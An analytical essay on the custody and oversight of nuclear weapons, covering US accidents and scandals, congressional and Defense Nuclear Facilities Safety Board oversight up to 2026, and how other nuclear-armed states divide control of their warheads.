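Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and gave the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was there so that its crew could check whether the base's warning radar had survived if contact was lost. This safeguard created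 a new danger, because if the plane had hit the radar, the loss of both could have looked like a Soviet attack.

Sagan also found that the organisations learned poorly, because commanders had reasons to blame individuals and keep embarrassing reports secret. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations perform unusually well and had never claimed that those organisations could avoid all failure. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can treat a close call as evidence that disaster is coming, while its critics can treat it as evidence that the safeguards held.

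Minot fits Perrow's theory badly. Moving a pylon is simple, and the crews had a day and a half to notice the mistake. Nearly everything the Berkeley group considered necessary, including leaders' attention and regular practice, had declined beforehand. Malmstrom is closer to Sagan's account of why organisations fail to learn. The Air Force punished errors so severely that officers hid their weaknesses, and commanders learned little from the perfect scores they received.

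### Whether the holder made the difference

| Case | Holder | Causes | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford iodine, from 1944 | Army, then AEC | Pressure for plutonium; secrecy | Release of old records in 1986 |
| Rocky Flats, from 1952 | AEC and successors, through contractors | Production; self-regulation | An outside chemist; later an FBI raid |
| Taiwan shipment, 2006 | Air Force and Defense Logistics Agency | Weak controls; loss of focus | Taiwan reported it |
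| Minot, 2007 | Air Force | Low status of nuclear work; shortcuts; narrow inspections | A routine check at Barksdale |
| Malmstrom, 2011–13 | Air Force | Pressure for perfect scores; low morale | An unrelated drug inquiry |
| Y-12, 2012 | NNSA, through contractors | Neglected repairs; contractor self-assessment | The intruders surrendered |

The custodian's own routine checks caught only one of these six failures. This pattern holds for both military and civilian custodians, so reliance on self-inspection is the best single explanation of why the problems lasted so long. They began for other reasons. The main cause at Hanford was pressure to produce, while at Minot the force had come to treat handling nuclear weapons as an exercise.

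Hanford is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of military and civilian custody, because the same plant passed from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The largest radioactive releases happened under the Army, but it was fighting a war, and the AEC later deliberately repeated the most dangerous practice. Both kept the releases secret, so the people they had exposed could not hold them to account.

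Whether the custodian was military or civilian made some difference. Bomber wings neglected nuclear work because they had conventional wars to fight, a distraction that a civilian agency responsible only for custody would not have had. The NNSA's reliance on contractors left its officials believing they could not order a repair, whereas the Air Force could relieve a commander within days. Neither a single mission nor the power to dismiss commanders quickly was enough by itself. Y-12's guards had only one job but failed to stop the 2012 break-in, and the Air Force's dismissals in 2007 and 2008 did not prevent the later exam cheating at Malmstrom.

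### Closed records

Any such comparison depends on which failures have become public. Wynne had to make what he called a one-time exception to policy to confirm that the Minot flight involved nuclear weapons. The government did not formally declassify that fact until the Department of Energy's *Declassification Determination* (2010). The Air Force's full investigation was classified, as was the internal review of nuclear forces that accompanied Welch and Harvey's in 2014, according to testimony by Creedon (2015), who led it. Donald's report on Taiwan was released, with passages removed, after a freedom-of-information request. The Energy Department's 110-page review of the Y-12 break-in was heavily redacted, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014).

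Civilian failures may look worse partly because they left evidence outside the facilities. A chemist can find plutonium in a field, and a sick neighbour can sue, but an outsider has almost no way to detect a missing signature in a weapons bunker. Researchers also cannot calculate failure rates because they lack totals such as how many times the Air Force has moved a warhead without incident.

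## Legislators, auditors and safety boards

Outside overseers of a nuclear custodian need access to secrets that the custodian controls. In 1946 Congress addressed this by giving eighteen of its own members access. Since 1988 it has also relied on a small board of safety experts. Both groups had trouble getting information despite their strong legal rights to it.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

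The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), with nine senators and nine representatives. It could hold hearings, act on legislation and hire its own experts. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to keep it "fully and currently informed" without waiting to be asked. This was valuable because most committees have to find out that something exists before they can ask about it.

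When Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, it gave DoD more freedom to share weapons information with allies. In return, the committee added two safeguards, according to the Department of Defense history. DoD had to inform the committee on the same terms as the AEC did, and military agreements with allies could not take effect until the committee had had them for 30 days. In 1958 Congress doubled the wait to 60 days and gave itself the power to cancel an agreement by a vote of both houses.

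DoD interpreted its duty to inform the committee narrowly. The committee had said in 1954 that the duty covered pending matters, but Ramey complained that DoD's procedures required reports only on "significant" matters, and only after DoD had made a decision. By then the committee could object but had little chance of changing anything. It did not officially hear about the two-key system for Thor and Jupiter missiles until it asked. In 1960, the committee's inspectors in Europe found that the executive branch had also used "stockpile agreements" to bypass the 60-day review. It had made these agreements with two countries before concluding the formal ones that Congress could veto.

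The committee could influence what the executive branch did. In late 1959 the executive branch held up the plan to give allies Genie rockets at the committee's request. The AEC also needed the committee's support for laws authorising new plants. Ramey wrote of "keeping faith" with Congress, meaning that officials should keep the promises they made when they wanted a law passed. Officials who broke a promise would face the same eighteen members when they next needed a vote.

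### Watchdog and promoter

Critics charged that the committee had become the nuclear programme's promoter. The evidence for this begins in 1949, after the first Soviet test, when the AEC's scientific advisers recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb but the committee strongly supported one (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950.

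The committee also wanted more plutonium, and it published a chronology of its interest in the subject. Congress authorised $3 million in 1957 to study a new production reactor and $145 million in 1958 to build one at Hanford. Two of the four members of the committee's advisory panel on reactor products worked for companies in the nuclear business, including Gordon Dean, the former AEC chairman, who was by then a senior vice president of General Dynamics.

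The committee could still embarrass the people running the programme. It held public hearings on fallout in 1957. In March 1959 its chairman, Senator Anderson, published a DoD report showing that fallout in the stratosphere was coming down much faster than the AEC had predicted. An AEC commissioner had received the report in December 1958, and DoD had tried to keep it confidential.

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted a large nuclear programme under civilian control, so they were toughest when military officers or allies gained too much access to the weapons. They had less reason to press the plants that made the plutonium they wanted. Pollution built up at Hanford and Rocky Flats even though the committee had every legal right to know about it.

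### The end of the AEC and its committee

The AEC had a similar conflict of interest, because it was legally required both to promote and to regulate nuclear power. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs power station in Maryland, that the AEC had not met its duties under a new environmental law. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the agency. When the Act took effect in January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began licensing and regulating civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the AEC's other work, including the weapons laboratories and factories, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

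Soon afterwards, in January 1977, the House took away the joint committee's power over legislation, and Congress abolished the committee later that year. Several committees divided its work, and the armed services committees took over nuclear weapons. This removed a body too close to the programme, but Congress also lost a specialist staff that had followed civilian and military nuclear work together for three decades.

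The split between promotion and regulation did not extend to the weapons plants. The NRC can order the owner of a commercial reactor to shut it down, but the Energy Department ran the warhead factories and judged whether they were safe, and it still does both. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), an official presentation, quotes the legal description of the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these sites.

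### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988 as the first regular outside check on the nuclear weapons plants. Pressure from workers and residents and revelations of reckless operations forced the change, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them.

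The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board may examine the design, construction, operation and decommissioning of the Energy Department's defence nuclear facilities. It reviews the safety standards that apply there and investigates events or practices that could harm workers or the public. But it cannot issue orders or fines. Its main tool is a formal recommendation to the energy secretary, who must respond but may reject it.

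The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can still require the Department of Energy to report on a safety problem after the department rejects a recommendation. In 2019 the board recommended safety improvements at the Savannah River tritium plant in South Carolina, where an earthquake could start a fire and expose nearby workers to radioactive gas. The department rejected the recommendation. The board then required a yearly report on the department's progress in upgrading the plant's safety systems, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

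The board's authority covers only Energy Department facilities, not weapons in military custody, so it had no authority over the storage area at Minot in 2007. Even inside the department, the law excludes "the safety of atomic weapons", which the board takes to mean their design and operational safety. The board does cover the assembly and dismantling of warheads at Pantex and can investigate hazards to them there, but it has no authority over a warhead once the Air Force has it. No comparable board inspects the armed forces' storage sites.

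### Who decides what the board may see

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors, Defense Daily reported. Congress responded by narrowing the energy secretary's power to refuse access in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the department had wrongly claimed the right to decide what the board should see. The department and the board signed a memorandum of understanding in 2022.

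Disputes over access between the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Department of Energy resumed after a lull of about three years. The board had no denials to report in the first half of 2025. In the second half, the secretary formally denied no requests, but answers came late. In the first half of 2026, the department explicitly denied eight requests, and in July the board told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history" (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

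Several refusals followed a memorandum of 10 March 2026 from two senior officials, one of them Sosson. The officials told field offices not to give the board draft standards or records of internal deliberations, and to send headquarters any request that might exceed the board's authority. They argued that the board only advises, that some of its staff had asked for more than the law allows, and that the department must protect the president's executive privilege.

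In a letter of 29 April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board disputed three points:

- **Jurisdiction.** The law gives the board access to whatever it "considers necessary". The secretary may refuse only a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their duties.
- **Drafts.** Congress has forbidden the board to publish deliberative information, which would be pointless if the board could not receive any.
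- **Weapons.** The officials cited the exclusion for weapon safety but left out the next sentence, which entitles the board to the weapons information it needs for its work.

The board has the better reading of the law on all three. The officials were right that non-nuclear buildings and weapon design are outside the board's authority. But if the department can decide whether each request falls within that authority, it controls its own inspection.

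The dispute has stopped some safety work. Pantex uses electrical testers on nuclear explosives, and a faulty one could send stray energy into a weapon. The board's staff asked for 33 documents about the testers. The NNSA met the staff twice, then paused its cooperation on 11 March while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. By July the board still could not carry out its review of the testers. The NNSA also withheld the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic safety rules for two Pantex projects, describing those reviews as "intended strictly for internal purposes".

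In Nevada, the NNSA cut off the board's access to site databases and began blacking out parts of regular reports. It also barred the board's staff from planning meetings for subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November.

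### One member out of five

The board needs three members for a quorum and has had fewer since January 2025. Acting chairman Thomas Summers finished his term that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Summers delegated some powers to senior staff before he left, so the board can still inspect sites and require reports from the department.

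But the board can no longer issue formal recommendations. In October 2025 The Spokesman-Review cited a GAO warning that after a year without a quorum the board could offer "only nonbinding advice". The secretary had to answer formal recommendations, even if only to reject them, but could ignore informal advice. The board reached that point in January 2026, and by November the White House had still not nominated enough people to fill the seats.

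Congress contributed to this weakness. The 2020 law that strengthened the board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired. A president who does not want an active board can therefore leave seats empty as terms expire, until the board loses its quorum. Some Energy Department officials have since cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering requests. The board replies that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has.

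### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO can also audit DoD, so it can examine weapons that the safety board cannot. It is well protected from the departments it audits because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove that person. But its auditors usually begin work after a decision has been made, stay for one inquiry and then make recommendations.

GAO has also recently examined the safety board itself. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) found that the board had dealt with most of its earlier problems, which came largely from bad relations among its members. However, its staffing plan did not state who was responsible for each goal, how they would achieve it, or by when. This omission is more serious than it would be in an ordinary agency because the staff are doing almost all the board's work.

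Inspectors general work inside the government and investigate waste, fraud and mismanagement. The NRC Office of the Inspector General also covers the safety board. The office's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) put organisational health and use of resources first among the board's challenges for fiscal year 2026, ahead of staying focused on technical reviews.

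Inspectors general know their departments well, as the one at the Energy Department showed after the Y-12 break-in, but the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including those at Defense and Energy. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter in which legislators asked the Energy Department's acting inspector general to examine Project Velocity, which had revised 46 of the department's operating directives and cancelled four. The department says the project replaces procedural compliance with accountability for results. The legislators wanted to know whether contractors had drafted any of the new rules they themselves would have to follow.

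### What an outside checker needs

| Body | Right to information | Technical knowledge | Who controls its money and posts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee, 1946–77 | AEC, and from 1954 DoD, had to inform it unasked | Own experts and outside panels | Congress | Could block laws and new plants; could urge Congress to veto agreements with allies |
| NRC, civilian reactors only | Licence holders must supply it | Own engineers and inspectors | President and Senate fill posts; Congress sets budget | Can shut a reactor |
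| Safety board | "Prompt and unfettered access" to the department's defence nuclear facilities | Own engineers and site inspectors | President and Senate fill posts; Congress sets budget | Nothing |
| GAO | Can demand agency records | Auditors, with some specialists | Mainly Congress | Nothing |
| Inspectors general | Can demand their own department's records | Auditors and investigators | President can dismiss them | Nothing, but can refer crimes to prosecutors |

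The safety board has stronger formal rights of access than almost any other overseer, yet in 2026 the department could refuse its requests without any immediate penalty. A company that withheld safety data from the NRC would risk its licence. An overseer's power to stop an activity therefore matters even if it is seldom used, because it gives whoever holds the technology a reason to respect the overseer's other rights.

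One argument against letting a safety board close Pantex is that the board would then share responsibility for the condition of the nuclear arsenal, and plant managers might be less frank with it. Congress could instead give the board a narrower power, for example by providing that an exemption from a safety rule does not take effect until the board has seen the reasons for it. The board still could not overrule the secretary, but withholding those reasons would delay the exemption.

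Technical staff are the hardest of these resources to replace. Judging whether plutonium is stored safely takes specialised training, and the board says the Energy Department itself often struggles to keep enough experts in preventing accidental chain reactions. The board's staff have kept working while the board lacked a quorum, which suggests that an overseer can survive the loss of its leaders for a while.

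Money has been less of a problem. Congress funds the board separately from the department it inspects and gave it $42 million for fiscal year 2026. The House's defence bill for 2027 would authorise up to $45 million for the board, $32.76 billion for the NNSA and nearly $7.2 billion for cleaning up defence sites, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*:

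$45 million ÷ ($32.76 billion + $7.2 billion) ≈ 0.0011, or about $1.13 per $1,000

A separate budget keeps the department from starving its inspectors of money. It cannot fill their empty seats or open a locked file.

### Restricted data

Secrecy is the most persistent obstacle to oversight because it can weaken every other safeguard. Most government secrets are protected only after an official decides that a document needs it, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists. The burden of justification therefore falls on whoever wants to discuss it.

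The rule limits who can be an overseer, since each one needs a clearance, and what overseers can do with what they learn. During the 1958 debate, House members asked how they would find out enough to vote on a secret military agreement within 60 days. The joint committee promised to tell them as much as security permitted. All of Congress held the veto, but most members relied on the judgement of the eighteen committee members who knew the details.

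Officials could also leak classified information when it suited them. In February 1960 the committee held a closed session on sharing weapons with allies, and a well-informed account appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning. Later, newspapers and magazines printed photographs of an American officer with his missile key while DoD still classified the two-key system as secret. Ramey saw that strict classification combined with selective leaks let the executive branch shape public debate. Committee members who followed the rules could not respond fully.

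In 1954 Congress created a second category of classified information, covering the military use of nuclear weapons, for the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission to protect jointly. Its name, "formerly restricted data", is misleading because the information remains classified. The Department of Defense stamped this label on its history of the joint committee, and censors removed the names of countries from the copy they later released.

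Some of this secrecy is justified, because a warhead design could help another state build a bomb and a map of storage sites could help a thief. These are reasons to keep information from the public, but not from inspectors with clearances. The safety board's law already makes that distinction by giving the board sensitive information but forbidding it to publish that information. In 2026 the department mostly relied on other labels, such as "predecisional" and "internal", and a clearance does not entitle anyone to see material with these labels.

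In the summer of 2026 the board also stopped posting its resident inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on reviewing documents for sensitive content, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Publicity had been one of the board's few remaining ways to put pressure on the department, because it could no longer make formal recommendations.

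## How other nuclear-armed states divide custody

Researchers have to piece together custody arrangements outside the United States from a few laws, official statements and retired officers' recollections, and they often disagree. But they can ask the same four questions about each country: who holds the warheads, who can unlock them or attach them to a missile or aircraft (called mating), who may order their use, and who inspects the holders.

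The best documented of these questions is who can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to Slocombe, in every case where anything is known, only the most senior political leaders can give the order. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) found in *Pressing the Button* that parliamentary governments tend to treat the decision as a collective one, even where the law leaves it to the prime minister. Presidential systems usually leave it to one person, and France and Russia come closest to the American model. The answers to the other three questions vary more, and the evidence is much thinner.

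### The Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet Union, like the United States, at first kept its warheads outside the defence ministry. Verkhovtsev (Верховцев, 2011), who had commanded the directorate that now holds Russia's warheads, describes their transfer to the Defence Ministry in *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Safety of Nuclear Weapons"). Between 1953 and 1958 the central storage bases belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which built the bombs. Military units did the daily work, much as American soldiers did for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The ministry then handed the bases, the warheads and the training centres to the Defence Ministry. Verkhovtsev dates this both to the beginning of 1958 and to August of that year, so the handover may have taken several months.

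In the same year, the US military's share of custody of the American stockpile passed one half. Two governments with very different politics had given their militaries custody of more weapons at almost the same time, which suggests that growing arsenals and fear of surprise attack mattered more than either country's ideas about civilian control.

The Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which reports directly to the minister, now has custody of Russia's nuclear warheads. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, makes the warheads and takes them back for dismantling, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *General Declares Russian Nukes Secure* (2007). In between, the directorate stores, guards, transports and maintains them. According to a Russian account published by the National Security Archive, it did all the warhead work for the 1962 deployment to Cuba. It would also oversee any Russian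 warheads in Belarus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) put the whole arsenal at about 4,309 warheads and reported that a storage site in Belarus was nearly complete.

Russia says it keeps its shorter-range weapons in central storage in peacetime. The directorate's troops apparently keep each bomb until they load it onto an aircraft ready to take off. Strategic missiles on alert already carry their warheads, so the directorate's custody of those warheads ends much earlier. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, a study of nine countries, could not establish whether the directorate needs a separate order to release warheads or whether the launch authorisation covers their release.

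Inside the depots, at least three people work on a warhead together, following what Verkhovtsev gives as the rule "listen, do, check". All staff take a polygraph test. Verkhovtsev's claim that no Soviet or Russian nuclear weapon has ever been in an accident cannot be right as it stands, because the submarine *K-129* sank in 1968 with nuclear missiles on board and the *Komsomolets* sank in 1989 with nuclear torpedoes. The claim may be true of the directorate's own depots, but the only inspectors he mentions there are military officers. Under arms control treaties, American inspectors counted the warheads on a sample of Russian missiles until the visits stopped in 2020.

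The security services' role is less certain. An informant told the CIA (1963) that the KGB guarded the warhead depots and escorted warheads to their units. Nobody has confirmed this, and the informant also said the army's artillery directorate ran storage and transport, which conflicts with Verkhovtsev's history. The informant may have known only about the ground forces' missiles.

### Who could launch in Moscow

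*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on Soviet and Russian command, describes a launch system that was normally disconnected. The supreme commander, now the president, first had to issue a "preliminary command", which connected headquarters to the launchers. Even then, the system would not carry a launch order until the early-warning network had reported a missile attack. A first strike therefore required officers at the General Staff's central command post to generate a false attack signal by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister. The chapter concludes that this let military leaders stop a supreme commander from deciding on a first strike alone.

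The Soviet design appears to include a check on a first strike that an American president does not face, but it gives little protection against the generals. The Russian president, the defence minister and probably the chief of the General Staff each have a *Cheget*, a communications briefcase, and the General Staff holds the launch codes. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) reports that some experts think all three men must agree to a launch, but most of the informed sources think that any one of them could start it and that the system does not technically need the president. According to the book's chapter on Soviet command, almost no information is public. The chapter relies on a handful of earlier writers, so its account of the first-strike check is also an inference.

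The Soviet Union had divided control of its nuclear forces among several powerful men, and some of them ran the coup of August 1991. The plotters, who included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. Russia's chief prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, later interviewed the officers involved. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button*, he concluded that control of the nuclear forces had been "in the hands of the supreme generals of the army and the KGB", and that a strike had not needed Gorbachev's approval.

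Moscow also had an alternative to giving commanders permission in advance. Its Perimeter system lets a command centre order retaliation without the leader, but only if the leader activated it beforehand, contact has since failed, and sensors have detected nuclear explosions on national territory. Rockets flying over the missile fields would then broadcast the launch codes. Designers considered a fully automatic version but apparently never deployed it.

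### Britain

The Royal Navy has held all of Britain's operational nuclear weapons since 1998, when the Royal Air Force retired the WE-177 bomb. The WE-177 never had a coded lock. It was "armed by turning a bicycle lock key", according to Sokolski and Tertrais. In the later Cold War, the air force's Strike Command also had standing authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack if it could not reach the prime minister or the ministers appointed as deputies. Its commanders could then have used the bombs without needing a code from a civilian.

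Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2007 that coded locks were "not relevant" to missile submarines because launching a missile requires so many people to act together. This argument has the same limits as it does for American submarines, and it does not explain why bombs at airfields also lacked the locks.

In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais report that two senior Cabinet Office officials, one military and one civilian, must be available to authenticate the order. Some historians have thought that the chief of the defence staff must add his own code, but former officials firmly deny it.

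Since 1972 each prime minister has also written a letter of last resort to the commander of each of the four submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. Prime ministers have had at least four options: telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to go under allied command. In the first two cases an elected civilian makes the decision, but without knowing anything about the war. The third predelegates the decision to the commander.

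In Britain, military and civilian bodies share the inspection of nuclear weapons. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, a civilian agency, licenses the factories that make the warheads, while a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence covers the weapons in service.

### France

The military division of France's civilian atomic energy commission (CEA) designs and builds the country's warheads. The air force and navy operate them. This resembles the American dual-agency system, except that France also has a separate force to watch the operators.

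In France, two chains run from the president down to the weapons, under rules called "government control" for which the prime minister is responsible. The implementation chain carries out orders. The security chain checks that each order came from the president and that the forces do exactly what it requires. A special unit of the Gendarmerie, the military police, usually runs the security chain and reports to the defence minister's personal office instead of the officers it is checking. A general with nuclear experience inspects the whole system and reports directly to the president. No other country in Lewis and Tertrais's study has publicly described such a complete parallel check.

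French control was once much looser. President Charles de Gaulle thought his commanders would recognise his voice on the telephone. In April 1961 a group of generals seized Algiers to stop him from giving up Algeria, while a nuclear device was at the French test site in the Sahara. Sokolski and Tertrais describe the site and the device as objects of "competing loyalties". France exploded the device on 25 April, before the coup collapsed, and created the gendarmerie unit three years later. The coup may have been the reason for creating the unit, but the dates alone do not prove it.

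The Gendarmerie is part of the armed forces, so France's warheads remain in military custody. France divides that custody so that anyone who wanted to misuse a warhead would need help from people who report to different superiors.

### China

Official Chinese papers place the nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party committee that runs the armed forces. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and was the only civilian among the seven men the party chose for it in 2017. Lewis and Tertrais infer that the decision to use nuclear weapons would probably be his alone, though he might consult the party's Politburo Standing Committee.

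China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, has a separate organisation for warheads. Outside analysts believe that it keeps most of them at a central complex in the Qinling mountains and smaller numbers near the missile bases. The analyst Gregory Kulacki also says that missiles and warheads come under different commands, each of which needs its own order from the top leadership. If he is right, a missile brigade that rebelled would have no warheads for its missiles. China has never confirmed this.

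China's Communist Party has had reason to worry about rebellion. During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966, rival factions split the main nuclear research centre and fought for influence in the missile force. In October 1966 the force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas, a test that some observers considered unauthorised. Around December the party boss of Xinjiang apparently hinted that he might seize the nuclear test site there. Sokolski and Tertrais count these episodes among the most serious losses of control in any nuclear state.

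Recent purges have included the Rocket Force's leaders. In 2023 Xi replaced both its commander and its political commissar. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, among them the new Rocket Force commander, Wang Houbin, and He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia. The purges show that the party can remove any general, but they also leave fewer experienced people to question a mistaken order. Nobody outside the leadership knows who would take over the nuclear forces if Xi died suddenly, and Lewis and Tertrais expected a succession crisis even before the purges.

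China's central storage of warheads is declining as its forces move to higher readiness. When Lewis and Tertrais wrote in 2019, China still kept warheads and missiles apart, but a submarine on combat patrol cannot keep them apart. American officials have since reported almost continuous submarine patrols, missiles in some of China's new silos, and preparations to launch on warning of an attack. They have not shown how many of those missiles carry warheads. The submarines' missiles might be controlled by the navy, by the Rocket Force, or by both, with naval officers running the boat and Rocket Force officers controlling the warheads. Shared control would preserve some separation, but Lewis and Tertrais found little agreement about which arrangement China would choose.

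### India

India came closer than any other current nuclear power to the American arrangement of the late 1940s. Scientists at the Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores, and the Defence Ministry's research organisation, also run largely by civilians, held the rest of the warhead. The armed forces held the aircraft and missiles. No single organisation had a usable weapon until the prime minister ordered the parts to be assembled.

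An order to use India's nuclear weapons would come from the nuclear command authority's Political Council, which the prime minister chairs. An official military doctrine published in 2017 says the final decision "rests solely with the prime minister". The national security adviser, usually a civilian, heads the council that carries out the order, and may also authenticate it. In Narang's view, a prime minister might not be able to release weapons in practice without the adviser, who connects the political leaders to the military's Strategic Forces Command.

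The 2017 doctrine also describes that command as controlling all of India's warheads and delivery systems. Taken literally, this means the scientists have lost custody. But "control" might refer only to planning and operations, and the government has not explained the wording.

India's weapons are better evidence of a change. India has tested its long-range Agni-V missile from a sealed canister since 2015. The canister protects the missile for years and cuts launch time, but much of that advantage is lost if technicians must first open the canister and fit a warhead. Analysts therefore infer that some canisters hold missiles with warheads already fitted, or would in a crisis. The government also announced in 2018 that *Arihant*, its first missile submarine, had completed a deterrence patrol. If the submarine carried nuclear warheads, its crew had full custody of them, because nobody could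 have delivered the cores at sea.

It is unclear what has replaced the scientists' custody of India's cores. A former head of the Strategic Forces Command says that more than one person must authorise release at every level. But Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan, and not India, as the countries known to use coded locks or similar devices. Outside inspection is also weak. In 2000 India removed its main nuclear weapons laboratory from the atomic safety regulator's supervision.

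### Pakistan

Civilians formally lead Pakistan's nuclear command. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, and a 2010 law set its membership at five civilian ministers, including the prime minister, and four military chiefs. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, is a military headquarters that manages the weapons, the laboratories and their security. Missile units do not control warheads in peacetime, and a former officer of the division says the enabling code is split among three people.

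Lewis and Tertrais suggest that the officers probably decide in practice because they have a majority on the committee that deals with use. The numbers do not support this. Even with the head of the Strategic Plans Division added to the four chiefs, the committee would split evenly:

5 civilians : 4 chiefs + 1 secretary = 5 : 5

Pakistan's army dominates because it has repeatedly removed governments and runs the organisation that holds the nuclear weapons. Civilians therefore have formal authority over the weapons' use but almost no independent means of checking that organisation.

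Pakistan's formal balance between civilian and military authority also changed in November 2025, when parliament passed the 27th amendment to the constitution within days and the president approved it on the 13th. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) describes the amendment as widely seen as dismantling the last of civilian rule. The army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, gained formal command of the navy and air force as chief of defence forces. The amendment also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command. RANE's *Pakistan's New Constitutional Amendment Reforms the Military and Judiciary* (2025) describes the commander as responsible for the nuclear forces.

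An accompanying law, The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), set the terms of the new post:

- The commander must be an army general.
- The prime minister makes the appointment, but on the army chief's recommendation.
- A term lasts three years, and the prime minister can extend or renew it, again on the army chief's recommendation.
- No court may question the appointment.
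- The usual rules on a general's retirement and removal do not apply during the term.

The same law abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, who held one of the four military seats on the command authority and could have come from any service. It does not define what the new commander controls, or whether the Strategic Plans Division still holds the warheads. The army's control over the appointment is documented, but RANE's account of the job goes beyond the text of the Army Act.

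### The Khan network

Pakistan also had the worst known failure of custody over nuclear technology, and it involved a civilian. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, ran the laboratory at Kahuta that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bombs. From the late 1980s he and a group of foreign middlemen sold centrifuge designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Centrifuges are used to enrich uranium for bombs, the hardest part of a weapons programme. Libya also received drawings for a warhead.

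In October 2003, American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and President Pervez Musharraf, a general who had taken power in a coup, pardoned him the next day. The government insisted that Khan had acted without its knowledge. Many outside researchers doubt that he could have shipped heavy equipment abroad for so long without help from some officers. However, Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

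Pakistan had given Khan money, secrecy and great freedom so that he could buy parts abroad despite export controls, and the security staff at his laboratory largely answered to him. He used the same suppliers to sell nuclear technology. No warhead is known to have left the country, so guards and locks on the finished weapons would have made no difference. The Strategic Plans Division took over supervision of the laboratories after 1999, and Musharraf removed Khan from Kahuta in 2001. These changes probably made similar sales less likely, but they also gave the military control of the only part of the programme that scientists had run themselves.

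### Israel and South Africa

Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons and has published nothing about who holds them. According to Lewis and Tertrais, arrangements dating from 1967 require the prime minister to involve at least one other authority, probably the defence minister. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that a launch needed three keys, held by representatives of the civilian and military leadership, but nobody has confirmed this. Prime ministers have sometimes served as their own defence minister, and it is unclear who the second person would then be.

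South Africa made six bombs in the 1980s and took them apart before the end of white minority rule. Armscor, the state arms company, built and stored them. Each bomb used a simple design that fired one piece of enriched uranium into another. Armscor kept the front and rear halves of each bomb in separate vaults, so that neither an accident nor a single intruder could produce a nuclear explosion.

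President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, after South Africa had dismantled its bombs, and invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to examine the sites and records. No other state that built its own nuclear weapons has allowed outsiders to check its whole programme in this way. Even so, Sokolski and Tertrais's book mentions that it was difficult to account for all the uranium South Africa had enriched for weapons.

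### The arrangements compared

An asterisk marks an answer that rests on inference, anonymous sources or disputed accounts.

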